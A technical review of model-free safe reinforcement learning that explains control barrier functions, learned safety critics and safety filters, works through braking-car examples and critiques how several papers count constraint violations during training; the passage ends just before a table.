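In discrete time, a control barrier function h gives each state a number, which is negative throughout the failure set. In every state with h(s) ≥ 0, at least one action must lead to a next state s′ with

$$h(s') \ge (1-\alpha)\, h(s)$$

where the designer chooses α between 0 and 1. If h starts at zero or above and the agent takes only actions that satisfy this condition, h never becomes negative and the agent never fails.

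The car's safety value, its distance minus the speed squared over 10, is such a function because full braking leaves it unchanged. At 60 m and 20 m/s it equals 20, and each tenth of a second of coasting lowers it by 2. With α = 0.1, it may fall from 20 to 18, so the car may coast for one step. From 18 it may fall only to 16.2, so the car must start braking slightly. The table shows what happens if the car never brakes harder than the condition requires.

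| Time | Distance | Speed | h | Braking required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 60.0 m | 20.0 m/s | 20.0 | 0 m/s² |
| 1 s | 40.6 m | 18.3 m/s | 7.0 | 3.1 m/s² |
| 2 s | 24.0 m | 14.7 m/s | 2.4 | 4.2 m/s² |
| 3 s | 11.5 m | 10.3 m/s | 0.8 | 4.6 m/s² |

Since h loses at most a tenth of its value per step, it never reaches zero, and the car eventually creeps towards the wall more and more slowly. With α = 1, h only has to stay nonnegative, so the car could coast to 40 m but would then have to brake at full strength.

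The condition has to hold at every state in the set, because each step is safe only if the next state also has an acceptable action. Suppose a designer uses the distance to the wall as h. At 30 m and 20 m/s, the car can no longer stop before the wall, but it still satisfies the condition, because full braking brings it to 28.0 m and the condition requires only 27 m. The car also satisfies the condition on the next seven steps. Then, at 15.6 m and 16 m/s, no pedal setting satisfies it, and the car hits the wall.

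This is much stronger than what training normally achieves. Training minimizes an average error, which can be tiny even when the condition fails in a few states. If it failed in 0.1% of states and the car encountered states at random, at ten steps per second the car would have a 95% chance of reaching one of those states within five minutes. The real risk could be higher, since maximizing reward tends to bring the car near the boundary. Ruling out such failures requires formal verification of the network, which a later section covers.

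### Scoring the action instead of the next state

Control engineers usually write barrier functions by hand. According to *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning* (Guerrier, Fouad and Beltrame, 2024), the basic versions need a model of the system, and a good function can be hard to construct. Learning the function h from data helps with construction but doesn't remove the need for a model. To test an action, the filter must predict the next state s′ and compute h(s′) before the agent acts, but a model-free agent observes s′ only after taking the action.

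He, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints*, get around this by learning a score B(s,a) for the state and the action together. The score is a *state-action control barrier function* if there is a set of states, none of them failures, with two properties:

- In each state of the set, some action has B(s,a) ≥ 0.
- Every action with B(s,a) ≥ 0 leads to another state of the set.

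The filter can then test an action by evaluating a network, without predicting where the action leads. The network's scores capture the dynamics only implicitly. But the network has to learn a function of more variables, which takes more data.

He and colleagues give two main ways to learn the score. The first is reinforcement learning with the undiscounted safety equation. With g(s) as the safety margin, the loss over the observed transitions is

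$$\sum \left( \min\{g(s),\, \max_{a'} B(s',a')\} - B(s,a) \right)^2 - \rho \sum B(s,a)$$

The first term pulls the score towards a solution of the equation. The equation's false solutions are too cautious, so the second term rewards higher scores to find the largest safe set. He and colleagues prove that any exact solution is a valid barrier as long as it accepts at least one action somewhere. I would be careful with ρ, though, because if the learner holds the target fixed during each update, the loss is lowest when the score is ρ/2 above the target, which overstates safety.

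The second way needs an expert controller that is safe from some starting states. Nobody has to know its formula or the exact set where it works. The procedure has three steps:

1. Run the expert from many random starts (10,000 in the experiments, for up to 200 steps each).
2. Mark the states of every run that broke no constraint and ended in a region where the task is finished or the vehicle can remain safe.
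3. Train B(s,a) together with a second network b(s) that scores states. The loss rewards high values of b and penalizes violations of three rules.

The first rule is that b(s) ≤ 0 in unmarked states. The second is that the expert's action in a marked state has B(s,a) ≥ β b(s). The third is that b(s′) ≥ B(s,a) for sampled actions in marked states. The second rule means the filter can always fall back on the expert's action. The third means an accepted action leads to a state with b(s′) ≥ 0, where the same argument applies. In the experiments, β was 0.1, and the penalty weights were 1 for the first rule and 10 for the other two.

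This version's guarantee still holds if the second and third rules are broken by up to ε, provided the filter accepts scores down to −ε(1+β)/(1−β) and the designer trains it on constraints that are stricter than the real ones by 2ε/(1−β). Without the lower threshold, the errors could leave the filter with no acceptable action, and the stricter constraints compensate for lowering it. He and colleagues found ε = 0.083, which requires a tightening of about 0.18, and they used 0.2. With β = 0.9, the same error would require a tightening of 1.66 in an arena that extends only 2.6 from its center. They checked ε on the training samples and extended it to other states with a statistical bound, which limits how common larger errors are but can't exclude them.

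The reinforcement learning version has no such guarantee, and its errors could in principle grow without bound. But it learned a larger safe set, so He and colleagues used it for their main test. A simulated vehicle with four state variables had to reach a target among obstacles from 141 starting states. The table gives the percentage of runs without a violation.

| Task policy | No filter | Filter with a learned model | State-action filter |
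|---|---|---|---|
| Steers straight for the target | 58.2 | 79.4 | 100 |
| Deep reinforcement learning, no safety term | 70.9 | 79.4 | 96.5 |
| Deep reinforcement learning, penalty for violations | 82.3 | 89.4 | 100 |

He and colleagues think the filter with a learned model did worse because errors in the model add to errors in the barrier. The state-action filter took about 2 milliseconds per decision, compared with 33 for a controller that planned 20 steps ahead. But all 141 starting states lay inside the learned safe set, so the 96.5% in the second row means that five runs failed from states the function had labeled safe. Training used a million randomly sampled states and actions, and He and colleagues acknowledge that collecting such data inevitably violates the constraints.

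*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) also compares the two designs, using a simulated four-legged robot. The version of the filter that predicted the next state with the simulator's nominal equations raised false alarms when the robot was pushed hard on uneven ground. The state-action version handled the pushes better, but it did worse than the first when the robot's actions were very noisy.

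### An ordinary value function as a barrier

*Value Functions as Control Barrier Functions* (Tan, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) shows that standard Q-learning can also produce a barrier function, using only a damage signal. The agent earns 1 for each step that ends outside the failure set and 0 for a step that enters it, which ends the episode.

From a safe state, the best policy earns 1 forever, so the value is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ). From a doomed state that can last at most k more steps, the value is at most (1−γᵏ)/(1−γ). If no doomed state lasts longer than H steps, then any threshold R with

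$$\frac{1-\gamma^H}{1-\gamma} < R \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

separates the safe states from the rest. The function h = V − R is then a barrier function, because it is negative in every failed or doomed state, and in a safe state some action keeps the value at its maximum.

For the car with γ = 0.99, safe states have a value of 100. At speeds up to 20 m/s and ten steps per second, a doomed car lasts at most 40 steps, so doomed states have a value of at most 33. The learned values can therefore be off by up to about 33 everywhere, and a threshold can still separate safe states from doomed ones. Tan and colleagues call their bound very permissive, which is fair when failure comes quickly. But if the controller makes a hundred decisions per second with the same γ, a doomed car can last 400 steps, the value of a doomed state can reach 98.2, and the tolerable error shrinks to 0.9.

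The theorem also assumes that outcomes are deterministic. If an action has an even chance of causing an immediate crash and is otherwise perfectly safe, its value is 50. Tan and colleagues used 50 as the threshold in their experiments, so their filter would accept the action.

They tested the method on CartPole, a standard task in which a cart balances a pole, and measured *validity* and *coverage* on sampled states. Validity is the fraction of states where the barrier conditions hold with α = 0.1, and coverage is the fraction that the function labels safe.

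| Network | Validity | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| Output limited to the possible range of values | 0.75 | 0.48 |
| Plain, also trained towards 0 in sampled failure states | 0.60 | 0.60 |

A network with both changes reached a validity of about 100%. The plain network broke the conditions in about half of the states, although the policy that followed its highest values earned 493 out of a possible 500. A policy needs accurate values only along the route it takes, so a network can produce a high reward and still misjudge another policy's actions. When Tan and colleagues used the plain network to filter random actions, the pole stayed up for only about nine steps on average. Even the best network didn't prevent failure in every episode. Tan and colleagues attribute this to measuring validity on a sample of states.

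They also trained filters for three simulated walking robots from existing recordings, so training required no new failures. The filters again had to correct random actions. Recordings of random behavior gave the best results on two of the three robots, ahead of recordings of experts, who rarely get into the situations a filter has to recognize.

### Propose, score, accept or replace

With a score and a threshold, a filter works as follows at each step:

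1. The task policy proposes an action.
2. The safety critic scores it.
3. If the score is above the threshold, the agent executes the action.
4. Otherwise, the filter picks a replacement.

A *switching filter* replaces the action with a backup, normally the action with the highest score. It leaves the task policy alone for as long as possible and then overrides it completely. This can make the controller jitter near the boundary, where small changes can push the score back and forth across the threshold. A *smooth filter* looks for the acceptable action closest to the proposed one. It often uses a barrier condition with α below 1 so that it can start with small corrections. In the car example, the switching filter does nothing until 40 m and then brakes fully, while the smooth filter starts to brake gently at about 60 m.

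Sue and colleagues use a switching filter. Their agent receives a reward of up to 1 for each step outside the failure set, with more reward the further away it is. If it enters the failure set at step t, it receives a penalty of 1/(γᵗ(1−γ)), which grows with t to cancel the discount. With γ = 0.99, a doomed state at the start of an episode therefore has a value of at most −82 if the agent enters the failure set 20 steps later. If the values are exact, the threshold between safe and doomed states is zero. The penalty reaches about 15,000 after 500 steps, which is one reason to limit the length of episodes.

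The threshold for learned values had to be much higher than zero. In a simulation where the shortest route to the goal crossed a forbidden circle, Sue and colleagues searched for a good threshold and chose 67. The filtered policy was safe in every test episode and earned a reward of 7.1. A policy trained with a Lagrange multiplier was equally safe and earned 2.8, while an unconstrained policy earned 46.4 but was safe in only 1.7% of episodes. The filter also worked on most policies it had not been trained with, although one was safe in only 98.8% of episodes.

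In hardware trials, the filter kept a soft silicone limb from bending more than 30 degrees, but it was very conservative. It had been trained in a simulator whose typical error was about 15 degrees, and its threshold had to be raised to 90. Theory suggests raising the threshold when values are inexact, but here the right amount was found by trial and error, so the evidence for safety is limited to those trials.

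The smooth filter has to find the closest acceptable action. If the equations are known and the control enters them linearly, this is a *quadratic program*, which a computer can solve very quickly. A learned score has no such convenient form. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) samples up to 200 candidate actions per step and takes the closest one that passes. Ju and colleagues instead treat the score as a straight line near the proposed action, which gives the correction in a single formula:

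$$a^* = a_0 + \frac{\max\{0, \Delta\}}{\|\nabla B\|^2 + \sigma^2/\lambda}\; \nabla B$$

Here a₀ is the proposed action, Δ is how far its score falls short, and ∇B is the direction in which changing the action raises the score fastest. The score comes from five networks that predict whether the robot will stay up over the next few steps, with extra weight on the more pessimistic predictions. When the networks disagree, σ is large and the filter corrects less. λ controls the size of this reduction.

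In this setup, the score may move at most halfway towards a margin of 0.5 in one step. If the last action scored 0.9, the next must score at least 0.7. Suppose the policy proposes an action that scores 0.5, and the score rises by 0.5 for each unit of the first motor command. If the networks agree, the filter raises that command by 0.4 to reach 0.7.

With this filter, the simulated robot fell less often than with an ordinary barrier network or no filter, and the advantage held as pushes and action noise became more frequent. Looking 25 steps (half a second) ahead worked best overall, while a critic that looked 50 steps ahead was harder to train and became too cautious. Ju and colleagues also compared their critic with an existing fall predictor. On flat ground, their critic predicted falls 30 steps ahead on average, compared with 12 for the existing predictor. On uneven ground, it misclassified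 17.6% of unsafe episodes as safe, compared with 24.8% for the existing predictor.

Smoothness matters particularly when a person proposes the actions. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) built a smooth model-free filter for a racing simulator and tested it with 83 people. Drivers felt more in control and more comfortable with it than with a switching filter, and safety was at least as good.

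*Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (Chuang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison. In 1,024 parallel runs, a simulated robot hand had to turn and move a rubber duck through 50 target positions in a row without dropping it. The paper tests a switching filter, a smooth filter like that of Oh and colleagues, and a *residual filter*, which is a second policy that adds a correction to every proposed action. This second policy earns a reward for each step without a drop, and larger corrections reduce the reward. The table shows the smooth filter at its most cautious listed setting.

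| Filter | Targets reached | Targets with a drop | Time to first drop | Average change to the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1% | 9.1% | 154 s | – |
| Switching | 79.3% | 8.2% | 154 s | 16.5% |
| Smooth | 82.0% | 4.8% | 230 s | 17.2% |
| Residual | 91.3% | 4.5% | 266 s | 15.3% |

The switching filter lowered the success rate by 13 percentage points and prevented hardly any drops, probably because a hand holding a slippery object has few good emergency actions left by the time the critic detects danger. The smooth filter nearly halved the drops but also interfered with the task. It had to search over actions at every step, whereas the residual filter needs one pass through a network.

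On the real hand, with four objects and motion capture to track them, the residual filter cut drops from 16 to 4 in 1,200 attempts, while success fell from 95.2% to 91.5%. With only a wrist camera, drops fell from 88 to 46, and 40 of those 46 were of a wineglass. These are good results, but a residual filter has no score or threshold, so it doesn't define a safe set that anyone could check, and its safety has to be judged from how it has performed.

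### When the filter has nothing good to offer

A filter can reach a state where no action passes the test. Failure may be unavoidable from that state, or the function may be wrong, like the plain distance in the earlier example. Most filters then use the backup action, which at best limits the damage. Others add *slack*, which lets the filter accept an action below the required score but penalizes the shortfall. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) points out that this turns a strict safety rule into a penalty that someone has to tune, which brings back a problem that constraints were supposed to solve.

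The opposite problem is a deadlock, in which safe actions exist but none of them helps with the task. If the task policy keeps steering the robot toward a target behind an obstacle, the filter keeps stopping it, and the robot may stand there indefinitely. Sue and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen with their filter because it uses no information about the task.

### When the gradient misleads

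A smooth filter has to rank actions by how safe they are, not just classify each as safe or unsafe. The exact value function of Tan and colleagues can't provide this ranking because it equals 100 in every safe state, so a car at 41 m gets the same value as one at 200 m. Even with a small α, a filter based on these values would let the car coast to the boundary and then brake fully. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes the same problem in filters that learn from yes/no labels, and proves that a smooth safety value requires a smooth margin. So a damage signal is enough for a switching filter, but a smooth one needs a graded margin or a substitute, such as Ju and colleagues' prediction of a fall within the next few steps.

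Even a graded score can have an unhelpful gradient. If a car is heading straight for a pole, swerving left and swerving right score equally well, so the gradient of the score with respect to steering is zero. A formula that follows the gradient then gives no direction to steer in, although either swerve would pass the test. A filter that samples actions would find one of them.

Where the gradient is small but not zero, the formula can produce very large corrections. With Ju and colleagues' setting of λ = 1,000 and a disagreement of σ = 0.1, a shortfall of 0.2 can lead to a correction of about 32, but many robots accept only commands between −1 and 1. The straight-line approximation is useless at that distance. Ju and colleagues try to keep corrections small by training the policy to propose actions that need little change.

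### When the policy leans on the filter

If the car is trained with the filter on, a policy that holds the accelerator down all the way to the wall earns at least as much reward as one that brakes by itself, because the filter brakes for it. Training therefore doesn't reward the policy for learning to brake. If an engineer later removes the filter, or the road is wet and the filter brakes too late, the car hits the wall.

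Training with the filter off avoids this dependence, but the filter will later take the policy into situations it has never practiced. Ju and colleagues keep the filter on and add an *anticipation loss*, which penalizes the squared difference between the policy's action and the filtered one, so the policy gradually learns to imitate the corrections. Chuang and colleagues finish training the task policy first and then freeze it, so it can't adapt to the filter. In one experiment, He and colleagues let the agent choose only among actions that the barrier accepts. That controller had no violations and a lower task cost than their filtered deep-learning policies, but it relies on the barrier for every decision.

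An engineer can measure how much a policy depends on the filter by running it in a simulator with the filter off. In Sue and colleagues' test, the unconstrained policy was safe in 1.7% of episodes without a filter. For such a policy, almost all of the safety comes from the learned values, and a single unsafe state misclassified as safe on its usual route is enough to cause a crash.

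## Counting violations during training and reducing them

A filter can block dangerous actions only after someone has trained it, and that training usually takes failures. If those failures happen before the experiment starts, a paper can report very few violations without counting them. To compare two methods fairly, a reader should add up both kinds:

$$\text{total failures} = \text{failures before training} + \text{failures during training}$$

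Failures before training may well do less damage than failures during it. An engineer who drives a robot into a wall on purpose can do it slowly, while a learning agent may hit the wall at full speed. But the earlier failures still belong in the total, as do failures in discarded runs, such as those used to find good settings.

The methods below run roughly from those that need the least prior knowledge to those that need the most.

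### Practicing on an easier task

In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) let the agent make most of its mistakes where they do little harm. Their method, SQRL, needs only a damage signal. The agent first practices an easier version of the task, such as walking slowly, and trains a safety critic there. It then learns the real task while the critic blocks risky actions.

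The critic estimates the discounted probability of failure, so low values are good:

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a) = i(s) + (1-i(s))\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q_{\text{risk}}(s',a')\right]$$

As before, i(s) is 1 in the failure set and 0 elsewhere. The policy chooses the next action a′, so a critic trained on a poor early policy will overestimate the danger, as with the poor driver in the first section. The agent therefore trains the critic on recent episodes in which the critic was already filtering actions.

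During practice, the agent prefers actions that the critic rates just below the risk limit ε, which shows it where the danger begins. On the real task, it samples several actions, discards those rated above ε and chooses among the rest. If all of the sampled actions are rated above ε, it takes the least risky one.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that this keeps the discounted probability of failure below ε if the critic is exact and the practice data cover everything the agent meets later. The proof also assumes that from every state outside the failure set, some action can lead to another state outside it. In a system without randomness, this means there are no doomed states, which removes the hardest part of the problem.

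Even with an exact critic, the discount can make the filter react too late. With the default discount γ = 0.7 and risk threshold ε = 0.1, a certain crash six steps away has a risk of 0.7⁶ = 0.118, which the filter blocks, but at seven steps the risk is 0.082, which it accepts. At ten decisions per second, the filter would react less than a second before the crash, while a car at 20 m/s needs four seconds to stop.

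The experiments used more forgiving tasks. A simulated four-legged robot practiced walking at 0.3 m/s and then learned to walk at 0.4 m/s. It fell about 5% of the time while learning the faster gait, and an agent without the critic fell about three times as often. In a navigation task with a narrow bridge between two lava pits, the agent fell 1% of the time. A simulated hand learning to rotate a cube dropped it least often with SQRL, although an unconstrained agent rotated it better.

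Srinivasan and colleagues don't report how often the walking robot fell during practice, which lasted 500,000 steps, as many as the real task. An episode lasted at most 500 steps, so each phase had at least 1,000 episodes. If the 5% refers to episodes, the robot fell at least 50 times on the real task. If it fell in 15% of practice episodes, as the agent without a critic did later, that adds at least 150 falls. The true number could be higher, because the robot began practice without knowing how to walk. The designer also has to tune γ and ε during practice, since tuning them on the real task would be unsafe, and every extra run adds failures.

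### A separate policy for getting out of danger

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, cause the early failures deliberately. For a maze, they repeatedly place the simulated robot at a random point and steer it into the nearest wall. They use the recordings to train a risk critic like the one in SQRL and a *recovery policy* that aims only to lower the risk. The agent then learns the task with a switching filter, which hands control to the recovery policy whenever the critic's risk estimate for the task policy's proposed action exceeds ε. The task policy learns only from reward. The critic and both policies keep learning from the results.

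When the recovery policy takes over, the agent executes that policy's action but records the result under the action the task policy proposed. The task policy can then learn that heading for a wall leads to backing away from it, which earns little reward. Without this relabeling, the agent rarely completed its task.

Thananjeyan and colleagues tested Recovery RL and other methods on six simulated tasks and one task with a surgical research robot, which had to reach a target without touching obstacles. They scored each method by dividing the number of successes plus one by the number of violations plus one. Recovery RL's score was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method in simulation and about 3 times on the robot.

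This score doesn't include the deliberate failures:

| Task | Recorded steps | Steps in violation |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | 8,000 | 455 |
| Navigation 2 | 8,000 | 778 |
| Maze | 10,000 | 1,163 |
| Lifting a block from among others | 20,000 | 363 |
| The same with a moving obstacle | 20,000 | 896 |
| Maze seen through a camera | 20,000 | 3,466 |
| Surgical robot | 6,000 | 649 |

In the first navigation task, the agent hardly ever violated the constraint once training began, so nearly all of its failures came before then. An agent with 999 successes and 9 violations would score 100, but counting another 455 violations would lower its score to about 2. The comparison with other methods that use a critic is still fair, because they all received the same recordings. The unconstrained agent and the one with a simple penalty in its reward did not, so the deliberate failures should count against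 Recovery RL in comparisons with those two.

The recordings could probably be made with far fewer violations. In the block task, 1,000 recorded steps worked well, and performance fell substantially only with fewer steps. If violations were equally common in this smaller set, it would contain about 18 violating steps instead of 363. Results were much worse without any recordings, but only slightly worse when the critic and the recovery policy were frozen after learning from them.

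Thananjeyan and colleagues also checked which policy was in control when violations happened. The recovery policy had already taken over in 83–86% of violations in the maze and 95–98% in the block task. The critic had detected the danger, but either too late or in a state from which the recovery policy couldn't escape. The maze settings suggest that late warnings were part of the problem. With γ = 0.5 and ε = 0.15, a certain collision three steps away has a risk of 0.125, which the filter accepts. A higher γ would give earlier warnings, but when γ was too high, the critic could no longer separate safe states from unsafe ones.

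On the surgical robot, the recovery policy was never in control when a violation happened, so the problem there was the critic. A version of Recovery RL that plans its recovery with a learned model did much better on the two block tasks, so the best results on those tasks weren't model-free.

### Predicting the effect of one action

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, assume that the agent can measure a graded margin, such as its distance to a wall. Before training, they fit a small network to recorded steps, which predicts how the next action will change the margin. With m as the margin and a as the action, the prediction is

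$$m(s') \approx m(s) + w(s)^{\top} a$$

where the network supplies the sensitivities w(s). A *safety layer* then makes the smallest change to the proposed action a₀ that keeps the predicted margin above a minimum m₀:

$$a^* = a_0 + \frac{\max\{0,\; m_0 - m(s) - w^{\top}a_0\}}{w^{\top}w}\; w$$

Suppose a ball is 0.15 from a wall and has to stay at least 0.1 away. The action is its velocity, and each unit of velocity brings it 0.1 closer. If the policy proposes a velocity of 1, the predicted distance is 0.05, which is too close. The formula reduces the velocity to 0.5, which leaves the ball exactly 0.1 from the wall. When there are several walls, the layer corrects only for the one that requires the largest correction, which assumes that no two walls require a correction at once.

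This works for a ball whose velocity the agent sets directly, but much less well for a car. If a car is 30 m from a wall and moving at 20 m/s, full braking for a tenth of a second leaves it only 2.5 cm further from the wall than coasting does. The prediction also has no term for motion that continues without any action, so it treats a coasting car as standing still. Dalal and colleagues deal with inertia by starting the corrections early. In one task, a simulated spaceship had to stay 0.05 units from the walls of a corridor 1 unit wide. A car that may reach 20 m/s would need a gap of 40 m, even when it was moving at walking pace.

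In four simulated tasks with ten runs each, the agent with the safety layer had no violations. Adding a penalty near the walls to the reward did not achieve this at any of the six starting distances tested. But the violation counts come from evaluation episodes, one after each training episode, so they don't show how many violations happened in the training episodes.

The network learned from 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, each of which ended at the first violation. There were therefore between 0 and 1,000 violations per task before training, but Dalal and colleagues don't report the number. They have in mind systems such as data-center cooling, where a slow but reliable backup controller takes over when a temperature limit is reached. A violation there makes the system somewhat less efficient, whereas a robot arm without a backup would hit something.

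They also found that more accurate predictions don't always make a better safety layer. When they repeated one random action throughout each recorded episode, the network predicted the margin more accurately than when they chose a new random action at each step, but the resulting safety layer performed worse. The network presumably learned more from the varied data about actions it would later have to correct.

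### Expanding from a safe policy

The methods so far learn about danger from failures. Luo and Ma (2021), in *Learning Barrier Certificates*, argue that such methods can never reach zero violations in training, because they define safety by costs that the agent sees only after the harm. Their own algorithm, CRABS, starts from a policy that is safe but earns almost no reward. It repeats four steps:

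1. The agent collects data with a noisy version of its policy. It rejects any action that might leave the region it currently considers safe and falls back on the policy itself if no sampled action passes.
2. It trains five networks on these data to predict the next state.
3. It trains a *barrier certificate* h, which checks whether its present policy can ever leave the region where h ≥ 0.
4. It improves the policy's reward while keeping it inside that region.

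The certificate has the form

$$h(s) = 1 - \log\left(1 + e^{f(s) - f(s_0)}\right) - B(s)$$

where f is a neural network and s₀ the starting state. The designer writes B so that it is about zero in most states outside the failure set and above 1 inside it. At the start, h is then about 1 − log 2 = 0.31, and in the failure set it is negative whatever the network computes. The only thing left to learn is whether the policy stays where h ≥ 0.

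A small average error isn't enough for that, as the previous section showed, so CRABS searches for counterexamples. It keeps 10,000 candidate states and moves them towards places where h is nonnegative but one of the five predicted next states has a low h, then trains h on what it finds. The condition is harder to meet where the five predictions disagree, so the region starts small and grows as new data bring the predictions closer together. The search can still miss a counterexample, and Luo and Ma don't claim a formal guarantee.

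CRABS had no violations in four runs on each of four tasks, which involve a pendulum or a pole on a cart and have two to four state variables. The other algorithms had at least 80 failed episodes even on the pendulum, and several hundred on harder tasks. SAC (soft actor-critic), a standard unconstrained algorithm, earned more reward than CRABS on both cart tasks.

Recovery RL and SQRL failed about as often as SAC on three of the tasks, and Recovery RL had the most violations on the fourth, so their earlier advantage over unconstrained learning didn't carry over. The settings may be partly responsible, since the Recovery RL runs used γ = 0.6 and ε = 0.5. With these values, a failure that is certain to happen in two steps has a risk of 0.36, which is below ε, so even an exact critic would give only one step of warning.

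These totals exclude both sides' failures before training. Recovery RL and SQRL first learned from 40,000 recorded steps that included violations. For CRABS, Luo and Ma got the safe starting policy by training SAC for 100,000 steps, testing it every 10,000 steps and keeping the first version that was safe. SAC was one of the algorithms with many violations, but they don't report how often it failed during this preliminary training. In the cart tasks, the prediction networks also started from 500 safe recorded episodes.

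The value of zero training violations therefore depends on how easy it is to obtain a safe starting policy. For a pole that has to stay upright, an engineer could probably write a safe controller by hand, and then there might be no failures before or during training. Writing one for a walking robot would be much harder. CRABS also isn't model-free, because it fits a model of the dynamics. Luo and Ma identify learning that model as the main obstacle to using CRABS on systems with more variables.

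### Penalties that start before the harm

In *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Haitong Ma and colleagues make the stronger argument that an agent penalized only after harm can't learn a zero-violation policy, even by the end of training. A policy that never causes harm receives no penalties, so the agent loses its knowledge of the danger.

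This agrees with the ramp argument about violations during training, but the conclusion seems too strong for the final policy. The marking rule of Castellano and colleagues also learns only from harm, but its marks are permanent, so the agent retains what it has learned without new failures. An algorithm that stores data from past crashes can also keep learning from them. The argument applies better to methods such as PPO-Lagrangian, which discard old data after each update and lower their multiplier whenever the cost falls below the limit.

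Ma and colleagues instead give the agent an energy function, or *safety index*, that responds before any harm occurs. A common form, with the sign arranged so that positive means safe, is

$$h(s) = d^{\,n} - d_{\min}^{\,n} + k\,\dot{d} - \sigma$$

Here d is the distance to an obstacle, d_min the smallest distance allowed, and ḋ the rate at which d changes. The designer chooses the positive numbers n, k and σ. An approaching car has a negative ḋ, so driving faster lowers its index.

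With n = 1, k = 4, and d_min and σ close enough to zero to ignore, the car's index is its distance minus four times its speed. At 20 m/s, the index reaches zero 80 m from the wall. A car that coasts past this point receives a penalty more than a second before it becomes too late to stop. The agent learns from experience how each action changes the index, much as it learns a value function, so it needs no equations.

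The zero in the paper's title refers to the policy at the end of training. The agent can still crash while it learns how its actions affect the index. The early warning comes from the designer, who must know that distance and approach speed matter and choose n, k and σ accordingly.

### Asking a simulator before acting

Zhao, He and Liu, in *Model-free Safe Control for Zero-Violation Reinforcement Learning*, use the same kind of index but test each action before the robot executes it. Their *implicit safe set algorithm* sends the current state and a candidate action to a simulator, or to a neural network that imitates one, and receives the next state s′. In its simplest version, it accepts the action if

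$$h(s') \ge \min\{h(s),\, 0\}$$

A robot with a nonnegative index must keep it nonnegative, and a robot with a negative one must not lower it further.

If the proposed action fails the test, the algorithm looks for the closest action that passes. It searches outwards from the proposed action in several directions, with steps that grow exponentially, until it finds an acceptable action or leaves the permitted range. A binary search then finds the edge of the acceptable region along each successful direction. If no direction succeeds, the algorithm repeats the search from random points in the permitted range.

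This only helps if an acceptable action exists. For robots that move in a plane, Zhao and colleagues prove that one always does if the designer chooses the index so that

$$\frac{n\left(\sigma + d_{\min}^{\,n} + k\,v_{\max}\right)^{\frac{n-1}{n}}}{k} \le \frac{a_{\text{brake}}}{v_{\max}}$$

where v_max is the highest speed relative to the obstacle and a_brake the strongest available braking. For a car with a top speed of 20 m/s and braking of 5 m/s², n = 1 requires k ≥ 4. This gives the boundary of 80 m at 20 m/s, twice the distance the car needs. With n = 1/2 and k = 0.316, the boundary is the true stopping distance at every speed.

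In both cases, the designer has to know how hard the car can brake, so the second index fails on a wet road, as the dry-road boundary in the first section does.

The proof also assumes that the dynamics have no randomness, the time step is close to zero, at most one obstacle is critical at any moment, and the robot can produce every combination of acceleration and turning within its limits. Under these assumptions, the algorithm keeps the robot out of the failure set forever.

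In Safety Gym tasks, the algorithm never violated the constraint during training and earned 95% ± 9% of the reward of existing safe-learning methods. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian violated the constraint even with their cost limits set to zero. The algorithm also needed no crashes beforehand, because the only failures it needed were hypothetical ones in the simulator.

The algorithm is "model-free" only in that it lacks equations. It still needs something, such as a simulator, to predict the result of each candidate action, and that predictor is a model even if nobody can read its formulas. If the simulator overestimates the friction of a real floor, the filter will accept actions that end in a collision.

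S-3PO, a 2023 successor by Zhao and other colleagues, keeps the black-box monitor but adds an imaginary penalty for unsafe behavior that the monitor prevents. This encourages the policy to become safe by itself, which addresses the dependence on filters described in the previous section. The paper also reports zero violations in training, but the method still requires knowing what an action would do before taking it.

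### Two results from 2026

*CAPSULE* (Narava, Verma and colleagues, April 2026) fits a group of networks to one million recorded steps before training. The networks predict the next state and how uncertain that prediction is. A smooth filter uses these predictions to check each action against a barrier condition, allowing some slack when no action passes. Another network learns to add typical corrections in advance, so the filter has less to correct.

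CAPSULE is supposed to be cautious about uncertain predictions, but its formula subtracts the uncertainty from the predicted state. This makes sense for a distance to a wall but has the opposite effect for a speed limit, which is what the experiments tested. With a limit of 3 m/s, a predicted speed of 2.9 m/s and an uncertainty of 0.2 m/s, the true speed could be 3.1 m/s. The formula gives 2.7 m/s, so the action would be accepted. A working implementation would have to add the uncertainty for speeds.

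The tests used three simulated robots that hop, walk or run, with one million steps of learning and five runs each. CAPSULE had fewer violations on all three than TRPO-Lagrangian, PPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS, whose cost limits were set to zero. Narava and colleagues plot the violations in ten evaluation episodes after each update, but they don't give totals or report how many violations the one million recorded steps contained. Every method, including CAPSULE, had many violations with the running robot, whose episodes continue after it exceeds the speed limit.

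*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, August 2026) describes an agent that starts without recorded data. The agent knows which states can follow each action but not how likely each one is. It estimates an interval for each probability from its own experience, and every 1,000 episodes it recomputes a *shield*, a filter that lists the allowed actions in each state. An action is allowed if the agent could then stay safe for the next 100 steps with a probability of at least 95%. If no action qualifies, the shield allows those within one percentage point of the safest.

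Suppose an action's probability of failure is estimated at between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A *robust* shield uses the upper bound and blocks the action, while an *optimistic* shield uses the lower bound and allows it. Brorholt and colleagues use the robust version by default, but it can keep the agent from finding safe actions. Almost every action looks dangerous at first, and the intervals stay wide for actions the agent never tries. In an aircraft collision avoidance task, the robust shield restricted the agent to the first route that looked tolerable, although safer ones may have existed.

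To get around this, 5% of the agent's actions, or about five in a 100-step episode, are random and ignore the shield. When the shield restricted these actions as well, the agent missed better routes in two of the five test environments, which is the trade-off described in the ramp argument.

In two environments, the shield made a very large difference to the final policy, averaged over 100 runs:

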